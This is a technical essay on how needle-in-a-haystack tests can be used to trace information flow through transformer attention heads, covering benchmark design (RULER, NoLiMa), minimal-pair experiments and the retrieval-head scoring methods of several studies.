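# Needle-in-a-haystack retrieval as a test of how information moves through a transformer

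## Background: the needle test and the parts of a transformer it exercises

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a language model can find one fact in a long text. The tester inserts a short statement (the needle) at a chosen point in unrelated text (the haystack) and ends the prompt with a question whose answer appears only in the needle. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of synthetic tasks for long-context models, provides a standard example. The needle is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the haystack is either essays by Paul Graham or filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The question is what the special magic number for long-context is, and the correct output is 12345.

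Hsieh and colleagues call "long-context" the key, 12345 the value, and the closing question the query. Attention heads also have keys, values and queries, but these are vectors inside the model and are unrelated to the wording of the needle.

Greg Kamradt devised the test in 2023. He hid a sentence in Paul Graham's essays about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, San Francisco. His slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show that he tested GPT-4 at 15 needle depths and 15 context lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. The Decoder reported that recall fell above 73,000 tokens when the sentence was between 7 and 50 percent of the way through the document.

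Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that strong models now score at or near the maximum on the plain version of the test. It is therefore of little use for ranking them. This is not a drawback for studying mechanisms, because a model that finds the needle every time must contain some mechanism for finding it.

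### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. Depending on the tokeniser, 12345 may be one token, two ("123" and "45"), or five (one per digit). The model then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding to it, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single attention head often works in 64 or 128. Many components can therefore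 use separate parts of the stream without interfering, and the vector at one position can hold information about other tokens as well as its own.

Each layer has an attention block, made of heads that work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The MLP transforms the vector at each position without access to any other position, so it can change how the model represents the number but cannot move it to another position. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the small models they studied because they had much less success interpreting them than attention heads. That gap in understanding matters less for the needle test, which consists mostly of moving information from one position to another.

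The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, its score as the next token, is the dot product of its row with the final vector at a given position. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is too, and one can work out how much each head contributed to the score of "12345". The one complication is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before the dot product.

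### How an attention head reads and writes

At a position $t$, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream and compares it with a key vector at every position $j$ up to and including $t$. A softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_t^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(\mathbf{q}_t^{\top}\mathbf{k}_i/\sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $d_h$ is the head's dimension. The weights are positive and add up to one. This is the reading part of the head, the query-key or QK circuit. The writing part, the output-value or OV circuit, computes a value vector $\mathbf{v}_j$ at each source position and maps it back into the residual stream with an output matrix $W_O$. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, write the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ from one source position as

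$$\mathbf{o}_{t,j}^{(l,h)} = \alpha_{t,j}^{(l,h)}\, W_O^{(l,h)}\, \mathbf{v}_{t,j}^{(l,h)}$$

and the head's full output at $t$ is the sum of this over all $j$. In the running example, let $t$ be the answer position, where the model predicts the next token of its answer, and let $j$ be the position of 12345. Then $\alpha$ is how strongly the head reads the number, and $W_O\mathbf{v}$ is what it passes on per unit of attention.

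Different weights produce the two factors, so one does not determine the other. A head may put most of its attention on 12345 but write only that a number occurred, which does not favour 12345 over 54321. A map of attention weights shows where a head reads but not what it writes.

### Attention sinks

Because the weights must add up to one, a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. In most trained transformers it goes to the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the sequence. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B went to that marker in a typical prompt.

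Most of this attention moves very little information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, and in the formula above a large $\alpha$ times a tiny $\mathbf{v}$ gives an output near zero. Barbero and colleagues give an example from a first-layer head of Gemma 7B. The head responds sharply when the preceding token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker, whose value vector is the smallest in the prompt they examined.

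They argue that sinks help by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. When they changed one word of a prompt ("greatest" to "best"), the change spread much further through the model's representations if they had also removed the marker. Whether a sink forms at the first token depends on the model's design. Rizwan and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a gate that lets a head write nothing to its output cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A learnable sink parameter had less effect. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that it absorbed much of the surplus attention in some heads, while others kept using the first token.

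On a raw attention map, an attention sink at the first token can receive more weight than the needle in many heads. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at its source, which shows how much information a head moves from each position. Attention to the sink can also be a sign that retrieval has failed. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that when a model invented an answer, the heads that normally copy the needle were attending mostly to the first token.

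### From prompt to answer

Language models of this kind apply a causal mask, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and stores every head's key and value vectors for every position in the key-value cache. It computes the scores for the first answer token from the final vector at the last prompt position. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token adds a position, and the model compares that position's queries with the cached keys instead of processing the prompt again. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the time attention takes during prefill grows with the square of the prompt's length.

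Every answer token therefore has its own answer position. If the tokeniser splits the number into "123" and "45", the model predicts "123" at the end of the prompt and "45" at the position of the "123" it has just produced.

When the question comes last, the mask prevents it from affecting the vectors at the needle's positions, so those vectors are the same whether the question concerns the magic number or the colour of the grass. The model therefore has to identify the needle as relevant to the question later, in the question or at the answer position.

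### The routes open to the number

The embedding, MLP blocks, residual additions and unembedding all work on one position at a time. Attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens, as Barbero and colleagues note. If the model outputs 12345 at the end of the prompt because that number was in the needle, a chain of attention steps must have carried the information from the needle to the final position.

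The chain can be a single hop, in which a head at the answer position reads the number directly, or it can pass through tokens in between. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced a two-step route in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a small dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84", one to a line, and asked for the value of one word. A "gather" head in layer 16 collects the contents of each line into the newline token that ends it. At the end of the prompt, an "aggregate" head in layer 17 reads those newline tokens. With 20 entries, the intact model answered 85.6% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Both heads matter, but the model must also have other routes, since it still gets 62% right. The two-step route also shows that a head can deliver the number without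 attending to the number's own position.

Barbero and colleagues give a bound that covers all such routes together. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(0)}$ for the initial vector at source position $i$ and $\mathbf{x}_j^{(L)}$ for the vector at destination $j$ after $L$ layers. Then

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_j^{(L)}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^{L} \sum_{k \in \mathcal{P}_{i\to j}} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

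The left side measures how much a small change at the source can alter the destination. On the right, $C$ limits how much any one layer can amplify a change, and the sum runs over every path from $i$ to $j$. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ adds up the heads' attention weights for one step, plus a term for staying at the same position in the residual stream. A path with a near-zero weight at any step contributes almost nothing. The derivation holds the attention weights fixed, so it tracks content carried along a path and ignores how a change in the needle might change where other heads attend.

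Elhage and colleagues use the term "virtual attention head" for a chain of two heads in which the second passes on what the first wrote. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so there are a great many candidate paths. Elhage and colleagues found that these chains had little effect on performance in their two-layer model, but suspected that larger models would use them more. The gather and aggregate heads in Llama seem to be an example.

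All of this holds for a pure transformer. A hybrid model also has recurrent or state-space layers, which pass a fixed-size state from each position to the next, so the number can also move through that state. One hybrid in current use is Kimi K3. According to Rizwan and colleagues, 69 of its 93 layers are recurrent, and it replaces the plain residual sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. Attention may still do much of the retrieving in a hybrid. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads of Zamba2-7B from reading at the last position but left every state-space layer intact, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%. Guessing gives 25%.

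The needle test is convenient because the experimenter fixes so much of the route beforehand. The source is the position of 12345, the destination is the answer position, and the content that has to arrive is the number itself. Because the number is arbitrary, the model cannot recall it from training. If the prompt asked for the capital of France, the answer might come from the model's weights, with no position in the text to trace it back to. The experimenter can also replace 12345 with 54321 and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, so any difference between the two runs begins at the needle. Activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another, depends on pairs of runs like these.

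### Induction heads

Before anyone looked for heads that retrieve needles, Elhage and colleagues had worked out one copying mechanism in detail in two-layer models without MLP blocks. They named its main component the induction head. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the score of B.

This takes two heads in different layers. At every position, a head in the earlier layer attends to the preceding token and writes information about it into the stream, so the position of B contains information about the A before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the new A forms a query that matches this information. The head then attends to B, and its writing part raises B's logit. If there is no match, the head attends to the first token and has almost no effect. *In-context Learning and Induction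 Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies such heads by running a model on a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help predict the next token.

In the magic-number prompt, an induction head of this strict kind is better placed to finish the answer than to start it. Once the model has produced "123", the same token stands in the needle with "45" right after it, and plain pattern completion does the rest. Starting is harder. The prompt may end in "Answer:", and a colon does not single out the needle in a haystack full of colons. The search has to use "long-context" from the question, and the number's position needs some trace of that key from several tokens back. On the simplest account, then, one head moves the key to the number before another moves the number to the answer. (If the haystack contains only one magic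 number, a cruder match on "magic number" would do.)

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in larger models also match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context. They studied 34 transformers and disabled heads more than 50,000 times. They rated their evidence for the second claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large ones.

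Wu and colleagues guessed, by analogy with induction heads and an earlier copying network called CopyNet, that some heads perform a conditional copy-and-paste in long contexts. They used the needle test to look for these heads and called the ones they found retrieval heads. Bick and colleagues object that this treats heads as independently responsible for something that several of them do together. Settling such a dispute requires finding out which heads read the needle, at which layers its content moves towards the answer position, and whether the same parts of the model do this in other tasks.

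## Building the retrieval task

An experimenter can trace a number through a model only if the model can't produce the number without retrieving it from the context. Most of the work of building the task is ruling out other ways the model could produce it.

### The needle and its value

Kamradt's sandwich sentence was a single fixed fact, and a model trained on text about San Francisco might name Dolores Park without using the sentence. Hsieh and colleagues preferred the magic-number sentence because its separate slots for a key and a value make it easy to extend. *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning* (2024) fills these slots with a city drawn at random from a list of 69 and a random seven-digit number, as in "The special magic Paris number is: 2243738". Changing the key between trials matters when studying an attention head. If every question asked about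 "long-context", a head that responds to that one phrase would look the same as a head that matches whatever key the question names.

To rule out memory and guessing, Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, uses the needle "The secret passphrase is CODE", where CODE is five random letters and digits, new for every trial. Even with letters of one case only, there are about 60 million possible codes. The model may well have seen the filler text in training, but Bayram points out that this can only make the filler more familiar and cannot supply the code.

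The wording before the haystack can also affect how the model does the task. Hsieh and colleagues open their prompts with a warning that the text hides some special magic numbers, which the model should memorise. Because the warning comes before the needle, the causal mask allows it to affect the vectors at the needle's positions. The model could therefore mark magic numbers as it processes them, although the question that specifies which one to retrieve comes later. An experimenter who wants all the searching to happen after the question should leave the warning out.

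Their prompts end with the start of an answer, "The special magic number for long-context mentioned in the provided text is", which they added to stop models from refusing or explaining. This opening also helps in studying mechanisms because it fixes the position of the answer. The next token should be the first token of the number, not "The" or "Sure".

### Haystack, length and depth

When the haystack is a few short sentences repeated thousands of times, the needle is the only text that doesn't repeat. A head might find it because it is unusual, without using the question. Essays and books remove that cue, but they may contain another answer to the question. The needle should also go in after a complete sentence, as it does in the multilingual test, so that a broken sentence doesn't reveal its location.

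Varying the prompt length shows whether a mechanism found in a short prompt still operates in a long one. Setting the length in tokens fixes how many positions the model must search, but the same number of tokens covers different amounts of text in different models. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) instead measures length in characters, from 10,000 to 1 million, so the text stays the same across models while the token count varies.

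A prompt longer than the model's window gets cut, which can remove the needle. *HeadMem* (2026) placed needles at five depths in a haystack of 128,000 tokens and removed the middle of the text to fit the window. The needle survived in 80% of the samples, as expected if the cut always removed the needle at depth 0.5. An experimenter who didn't check would have counted the other 20% as retrieval failures. Memory also limits prompt length. Bayram searched for retrieval heads at up to 8,192 tokens, but most of the experiments that needed generated answers stopped at 4,096 because longer prompts did not fit on a 24 GB graphics card. Much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from prompts of this size, far shorter than the windows of current models.

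Varying the needle's depth distinguishes heads that attend to the needle from heads that attend to a fixed region of the prompt. Bayram uses depths of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A head that attends to the needle at all five depths is responding to its content. Depth 0 is an awkward choice because it puts the needle next to the attention sink.

Depth, however, is relative to prompt length. At depth 0.5, the needle is about 500 tokens from the end of a 1,024-token prompt and about 4,000 from the end of an 8,192-token prompt. Changing the length at a fixed depth therefore also changes the distance. To separate the effects of length and distance, an experimenter needs some trials in which the distance stays fixed while the haystack grows. Averaging scores over depth hides any effect of the needle's position, which Hsieh and colleagues list as a limitation of RULER because it gives one score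 per length.

### The number of needles and the length of the answer

Adding a second needle with a different key means the model can't rely on matching "magic number" alone, so a correct answer shows that it used the key "long-context" to choose between the needles. Adding more values or questions lets researchers study how a model carries out several retrievals in a row.

A one-token answer is the simplest to analyse, because there is only one answer position and one logit to explain. Longer answers give more observations per trial, but the later tokens are easier to predict because an induction head can supply them. Longer answers also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to search. If a model has an independent 99% chance of copying each token correctly, it gets a two-token number right in 98% of trials but a 32-token string right in only 72%. Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B sometimes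 located a 32-digit identifier in a very long text but failed to return all of its digits.

RULER scores an answer as correct if the target appears in the output, so a model that lists both 12345 and 54321 passes even if only one of them is the target. For causal work, it is safer to require the right value and no other.

### RULER's 13 tasks

RULER varies these choices systematically. It has eight needle tasks and five others, and the table gives a simplified example of each kind.

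| Kind of task | Example | Answer | What it adds to plain copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle (3 tasks) | The number for long-context is 12345. What is the number for long-context? | 12345 | Nothing, apart from keeping one's place in a long value |
| Several keys (3 tasks) | The number for long-context is 12345. The number for large-model is 54321. What is the number for long-context? | 12345 | Choosing a value by its key |
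| Several values (1 task) | The number for long-context is 12345. The number for long-context is 54321. What are all the numbers for long-context? | 12345, 54321 | Keeping track of which values the answer already contains |
| Several queries (1 task) | The number for long-context is 12345. The number for large-model is 54321. What are the numbers for long-context and large-model? | 12345, 54321 | Starting a new search with a new key |
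| Variable tracking (1 task) | X1 = 12345. X2 = X1. X3 = X2. Which variables have the value 12345? | X1, X2, X3 | Using the result of one search as the key for the next |
| Word aggregation (2 tasks) | aaa bbb aaa ccc aaa bbb. Which two words are most common? | aaa, bbb | Counting across the whole text |
| Question answering (2 tasks) | Document 1: (unrelated). Document 2: The bridge opened to traffic in 1932. In what year could cars first cross it? | 1932 | Matching by meaning instead of by shared words |

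The three single-needle tasks involve finding a number in repeated filler, a number in essays, and a 32-digit identifier in essays. Of the three tasks with several keys, the first adds three distractors to the essays, the second fills the entire haystack with needles, and the third does the same with identifiers as both keys and values. Variable tracking uses a chain of five variables. In one aggregation task, ten words appear 30 times each and all the others appear three times. In the other, the model has to find the three most frequent words in a text with a skewed word distribution. The questions come from SQuAD, where one paragraph contains the answer, and HotpotQA, where the model has to combine information from several paragraphs.

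Hsieh and colleagues chose the 13 tasks from 18 candidates after measuring how eight models' scores correlated across tasks. The four broad categories (needles, tracking, aggregation and question answering) formed separate clusters. This suggests that they test different abilities, but it doesn't show that different parts of the model are responsible for them.

A task also doesn't guarantee that the model performs the operation in the last column. On the task with ten common words, over 80% of Yi-34B's output at 128,000 tokens was a string copied from the worked example at the top of the prompt. Aggregation is also harder to trace, because every occurrence of a word contributes to the count and there is no single source position to start from. The needle tasks and variable tracking suit causal experiments better because their sources are known.

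In 2024 Hsieh and colleagues ran all 13 tasks on 17 models, with 500 examples per task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. All the models had claimed context windows of at least 32,000 tokens. The pass mark was 85.6%, Llama 2 7B's score at 4,000 tokens. Ten models still scored above it at 32,000 tokens, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro did at 128,000. The plain needle test had revealed almost none of these failures. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B found the single number in essays 99.6% of the time but averaged 66.6% over the 13 tasks.

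Those models are long out of date, and newer tests of frontier models use harder material. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes many long-context tests as saturated or not robust. Jain and Velingker gave GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several open models long lists of words, about 128,000 tokens in the synthetic version. One task was to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. The closed models did well on several of the basic versions, but performance fell steeply when the list also contained decoys with one pair of words out of order. Another task asked for all matching sequences instead of one. The list still contained only one, so the right answer was the same, but most models lost accuracy (Opus 4.6 gained). A needle task has no equivalent change, because a model that has found the key doesn't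 need to look at the rest of the text.

### NoLiMa: finding a needle without shared words

In all of RULER's needle tasks, the question repeats words from the needle, so a head that matches tokens can find the needle without using the sentence's meaning. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this cue. In one example, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share no word that identifies the needle. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden and inferring that someone who lives next to it has been to the city. A harder version replaces Dresden in the question with Saxony, the state where Dresden is located.

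The model can still copy the answer, "Yuki", from the text, but to find it, the model must connect the Semper Opera House with Dresden. It could make this connection while reading the needle, if an MLP block adds "Dresden" to the vector at the end of "Semper Opera House", or while reading the question, by going from Dresden to its landmarks. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Gema and colleagues later used this benchmark to look for the attention heads involved.

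Word order matters for a similar reason. If Yuki's name comes first in the needle, the vectors at "Semper Opera House" can already contain the name, and a head that reads those positions may get the answer in one step. If the opera house comes first, the causal mask keeps the name out of those vectors, and the model has to find the position of the name itself. Modarressi and colleagues tested both orders and found the second order harder.

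The haystack needs more careful preparation than in RULER. A mention of Dresden in a book would create a false match, and a character who travels there would be a second right answer, so Modarressi and colleagues filtered both out of their books.

GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short contexts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models fell below half of their short-context score at that length. When the question named the opera house directly, accuracy stayed close to the maximum for the same needle at the same distance, so distance alone does not explain the fall. These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, but the design is still in use. *HeadMem* and *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* both use needles from NoLiMa.

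### Minimal pairs

Accuracy shows that the number arrived. To find out what carried it, an experimenter needs two runs that differ in one known respect.

The simplest pair of prompts differs only in the number, with 12345 in one and 54321 in the other. The two numbers must have the same number of tokens, for instance "123" and "45" against "543" and "21". If one had an extra token, every later position would shift by one, and a state copied from position 900 in one run would land on a different word in the other. The first tokens should differ too. With 12345 and 12399, a tokeniser that groups digits in threes gives "123" both times, so the correct first answer token is the same for both prompts.

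The two runs differ only from the number onwards, so this pair isolates how the model moves the value. It is poorly suited to studying how the model finds the needle, because the key and the wording are the same in both prompts. A head that helps to locate the needle may produce the same output in both runs. Copying that output from one run to the other would then have no effect, however important the head is.

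A second pair of prompts tests the search. Both prompts contain both needles, 12345 for long-context and 54321 for large-model, but each question asks for a different key. The two keys again need the same number of tokens. If the prompt ends with a prepared answer that repeats the key, the key has to change there too. All vectors in the haystack are then identical in the two runs and the first difference appears in the question, so the pair isolates the choice between needles and everything that follows from it.

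Changing the question also changes the right answer, so heads that carry the number will respond to this pair too. Comparing the pairs helps separate the roles, because a component that matters when the question changes but not when the number changes is probably involved in choosing the needle. The order of the needles should vary across trials so that a component that prefers the earlier needle isn't mistaken for one that matches keys.

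The natural measure for both pairs is the difference between two logits at the first answer position,

$$\Delta = z_{\text{123}} - z_{\text{543}}$$

where $z$ is the logit of each number's first token. $\Delta$ should be positive in the run whose answer is 12345 and negative in the other. It can register effects that accuracy misses. When Bayram disabled part of one head at a time in OLMo-2-7B, accuracy stayed at 100% for each of the 30 highest-scoring heads. Bayram concluded that a single head has too little influence to overcome the model's margin, not that the heads have no effect. A logit difference measures that margin directly.

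### Checks before opening the model

The first check is to delete the needle and ask the question anyway. Accuracy should be practically zero for a random code, but it is often higher for real facts, which the model may already know. In RULER, Yi-34B's question-answering scores approached its score without documents as the documents grew longer, and some of its wrong answers matched those it gave without them. Another way to detect reliance on memory is to make the text contradict what the model remembers. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* adds a second needle to NoLiMa prompts that agrees with world knowledge in one version and conflicts with it in another. The models must also cite the needles that support their answer.

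The next step is to measure accuracy at a short length. NoLiMa compares each long-context score with the same model's score on contexts of up to about 1,000 tokens. RULER's variable-tracking results show why this baseline is needed. At 32,000 tokens, LongAlpaca 13B scored 17.0% and Together 7B scored 16.6%, but at 4,000 tokens LongAlpaca scored 8.5% and Together scored 89.2%. Together did worse as the context grew, while LongAlpaca could not do the task even at 4,000 tokens, so it makes sense to look for the heads that failed at 32,000 tokens only in Together.

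Comparing models requires checking how each one tokenises the needle. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) surveyed papers on models that handle numbers. Of the 109 papers that did not mention how their models tokenise numbers, 83 compared models that keep numbers whole with models that split them up. In a needle test, this difference means one model has to copy one token while another has to copy, say, five.

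Bayram's paired-sample protocol deals with part of the problem. Bayram wrote each trial as plain text, with a haystack, a needle and a position, before tokenising it, and then kept only the trials whose token counts fit every model's limits. All the models therefore answered the same questions about the same texts, so differences between them can't come from different inputs. Bayram repeated this with three random seeds to see how much the results vary.

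Even when models receive the same input, their results can differ because they tokenise it differently. A five-character code may be two tokens in one model and four in another. Choosing values that are a single token in every model removes this difference. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) uses a similar method in a different experiment, starting with 4,090 candidate strings and keeping only those that all 19 of its models encode as one token. The drawback is that the remaining values are fewer and more ordinary, which makes them easier to guess than random codes.

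The last step is to decide what to do with failed trials. Swapping states between two runs makes most sense when the model answers both prompts correctly, so it is reasonable to drop the other pairs, but this skews the sample toward easy cases. For example, say a model is right 95% of the time at depth 0.9 and 60% of the time at depth 0.5, with equally many pairs at each. If the two prompts in a pair succeed independently, 90% of the pairs remain at depth 0.9 and 36% at depth 0.5. The share of pairs at depth 0.5 falls from half to 29%, so a map of the important heads would mostly describe the easy cases.

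Requiring every model in a comparison to answer correctly narrows the sample further, to trials the weakest model can handle. Reporting the number of dropped trials at each length and depth, and weighting depths equally in the averages, corrects the imbalance between depths but not the selection within a depth, where the surviving trials may be the ones with the most distinctive needles. The failed trials are worth keeping for a separate analysis because a head that reads the needle in successful trials may also read it in failed ones.

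## Scoring attention heads by where they look

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and most of them do something other than retrieval while the model recites a needle. The simplest way to find candidate retrieval heads is to record where each head attends as the model answers. Wu and colleagues turned this record into a score between 0 and 1, and other researchers have since changed what the score counts and which parts of the prompt it covers.

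### The retrieval score

The model generates its answer one token at a time, always choosing the token with the highest logit. At every step, the experimenter finds the position to which a head gives the most attention. The step counts for that head if the position lies in the needle and holds the same token as the one the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense, the score is

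$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", each word is one token, and the model repeats the phrase correctly. One head might behave like this:

| Token generated | Token the head attends to most | Where that token is | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | eat | Needle | Yes |
| a | a | Haystack | No |
| sandwich | sandwich | Needle | Yes |
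| in | First token of the prompt | Attention sink | No |
| Dolores | Dolores | Needle | Yes |
| Park | Dolores | Needle | No |

The head gets credit for three of the six tokens, so it scores 0.5 on this test. It gets no credit at the second step because it attends to a copy of the generated word outside the needle, and none at the last step because it attends to a different word in the needle.

Only the position that receives the most attention counts at each step. A head that gives 45% of its attention to the sink and 40% to the needle's "in" therefore gets no credit for that step, while a head that gives "in" only 3% gets full credit if every other token receives slightly less.

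In this example the whole needle is the answer, so the model should reproduce all of it. But a correct answer to the magic-number question contains only the number. If the number is two tokens in a 14-token sentence, a head that copies it perfectly scores 2/14, or 0.14. For needles like this, it makes more sense to count only the tokens in the answer.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three sets of needle, question and haystack with 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 depths. They checked by hand that the model could not answer the questions without the text. A head's final score is its average over all the tests, and they call a head with a score above 0.1 a retrieval head.

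Wu and colleagues describe this threshold as copying in at least 10% of the tests, but a head that copies the entire needle in 60 of 600 tests and nothing in the rest has the same average, 0.1, as a head that copies a tenth of the needle every time. To tell such heads apart, they also report the activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one needle token. Twelve heads did so in every test in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on long texts, and 36 did in Yi-6B-200K. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the average and gives each head a 1 or a 0 at every token, because the heads that qualify change over the course of the answer.

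Failed trials lower every head's average score regardless of what the head did, because no head can score on a part of the needle that the model leaves out. When Gema and colleagues used the score, they kept only trials in which the output contained more than half of the answer's words.

The measurement takes relatively little memory because it needs attention weights only from the positions where the model generates its answer. FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention, never produces the full table of weights. The code that the user nightdessert published for *Retrieval Head* (2024) therefore processes the prompt with FlashAttention and switches to ordinary attention for the answer. This fits a 50,000-token prompt on a single 80 GB graphics card, but the score leaves out anything a head does while the model processes the prompt.

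The ranking of the top heads fluctuates over the first few tests and then stabilises. In Mistral 7B, Wu and colleagues detected the same heads when they increased the number of needles from 10 to 100.

### How many heads qualify

Wu and colleagues scored models from four families (Llama 2, Yi, Qwen 1.5 and Mistral), from 6 billion to 34 billion parameters. The shares were similar in all of them:

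| Average retrieval score | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 45% to 73% |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 25% to 52% |
| Above 0.1 | 3% to 6% |
| Above 0.5 (also counted in the row above) | 0.1% to 0.8% |

People often cite the study for the claim that less than 5% of heads are retrieval heads. The abstract gives this figure without a threshold. It roughly fits a threshold of 0.1, although in some models up to 6% of heads exceed that. A figure caption in the paper's first version, from April 2024, instead applies "less than 5%" to scores above 0.5. That is true, but fewer than 1% of heads score that high.

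The version published at ICLR in 2025 changes the caption to "fewer than 1%" but adds an inconsistency. It gives "(2.6 + 0.6)%" as the share of heads in Llama-2-7B-80K that retrieve more than half of the time. The list of top heads that nightdessert published for the same model has six heads scoring above 0.5, which is 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads. The 2.6% is therefore most likely the share scoring between 0.1 and 0.5, which would make the total of 3.2%, or about 33 heads, the share above 0.1.

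In the same list, the number of retrieval heads depends heavily on the threshold. The best head, number 19 in layer 16, scores 0.94 and the next scores 0.92. The third scores 0.80, the sixth 0.56 and the tenth 0.40. Llama-2-7B-80K has two retrieval heads at a threshold of 0.9, six at 0.5 and about 33 at 0.1. The top ten are all in layers 6 to 21 of 32, so at least ten more layers can process their output.

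Wu and colleagues tested whether related models use the same heads by correlating the scores of heads in the same position in two models. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context version, and 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version. It was 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model built from the Mistral 7B line. This is good evidence that further training mostly keeps the retrieval heads a model already has.

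The correlations between families ranged from about -0.02 to 0.04. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining, but the low correlations are weak evidence about whether the families retrieve in different ways. "Head 19 in layer 16" is only a storage location, and two models trained separately from random weights have no reason to put the same function in the same location. The correlation would be near zero even if their mechanisms were identical.

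### One pass instead of a generated answer

Bayram uses a quicker measure. The model processes the prompt once, and Bayram checks whether the token a head attends to most from the last position is anywhere in the needle, even if it doesn't match the token the model is about to produce. The head's score is the share of trials in which its most attended token is in the needle, and the threshold is again 0.1.

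The two measures also cover different parts of the task. Bayram's applies only to the first answer token, when the model still has to find the needle. With a ten-token needle, nine of the ten steps in Wu and colleagues' score come after the model has started to recite it, and an induction head can do those nine by pattern completion alone. A head that had no part in finding the needle could therefore have a retrieval score of 0.9 and score zero on Bayram's measure. Conversely, a head that attends to the word "passphrase" in the needle, and never to the code, gets the maximum score on Bayram's measure and a retrieval score of zero.

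Bayram calls the measure a proxy and checks it against a stricter copy score. For this, Bayram gives the model the correct answer as part of its input (teacher forcing) and measures the attention from the answer tokens back to the needle. One pass covers all the answer positions, and an early mistake by the model can't affect the rest of the answer.

### QRHead: attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that copying from a synthetic needle is a poor model of how language models find information in real documents. A head that finds a relevant passage by its meaning may never attend to a token that the model then repeats. Their alternative, QRHead, scores a head by the attention that the question's tokens give to the documents containing the evidence:

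$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d \in D^{*}}\;\sum_{t_q \in q}\;\sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D^{*}$ is the set of relevant documents, and $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from a question token to a document token. If the head's attention to the relevant document is 0.30, 0.10, 0.20 and 0 from the four tokens of a question, its score for that example is the average, 0.15. The head's final score is the average over all examples.

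The formula adds up attention weights instead of using only the highest-weighted position, so a head still gets credit when the sink takes the largest share. It requires a label for the relevant documents, but no generated answer or answer text. The sum can be larger for a long document than for a short one simply because the long one has more tokens.

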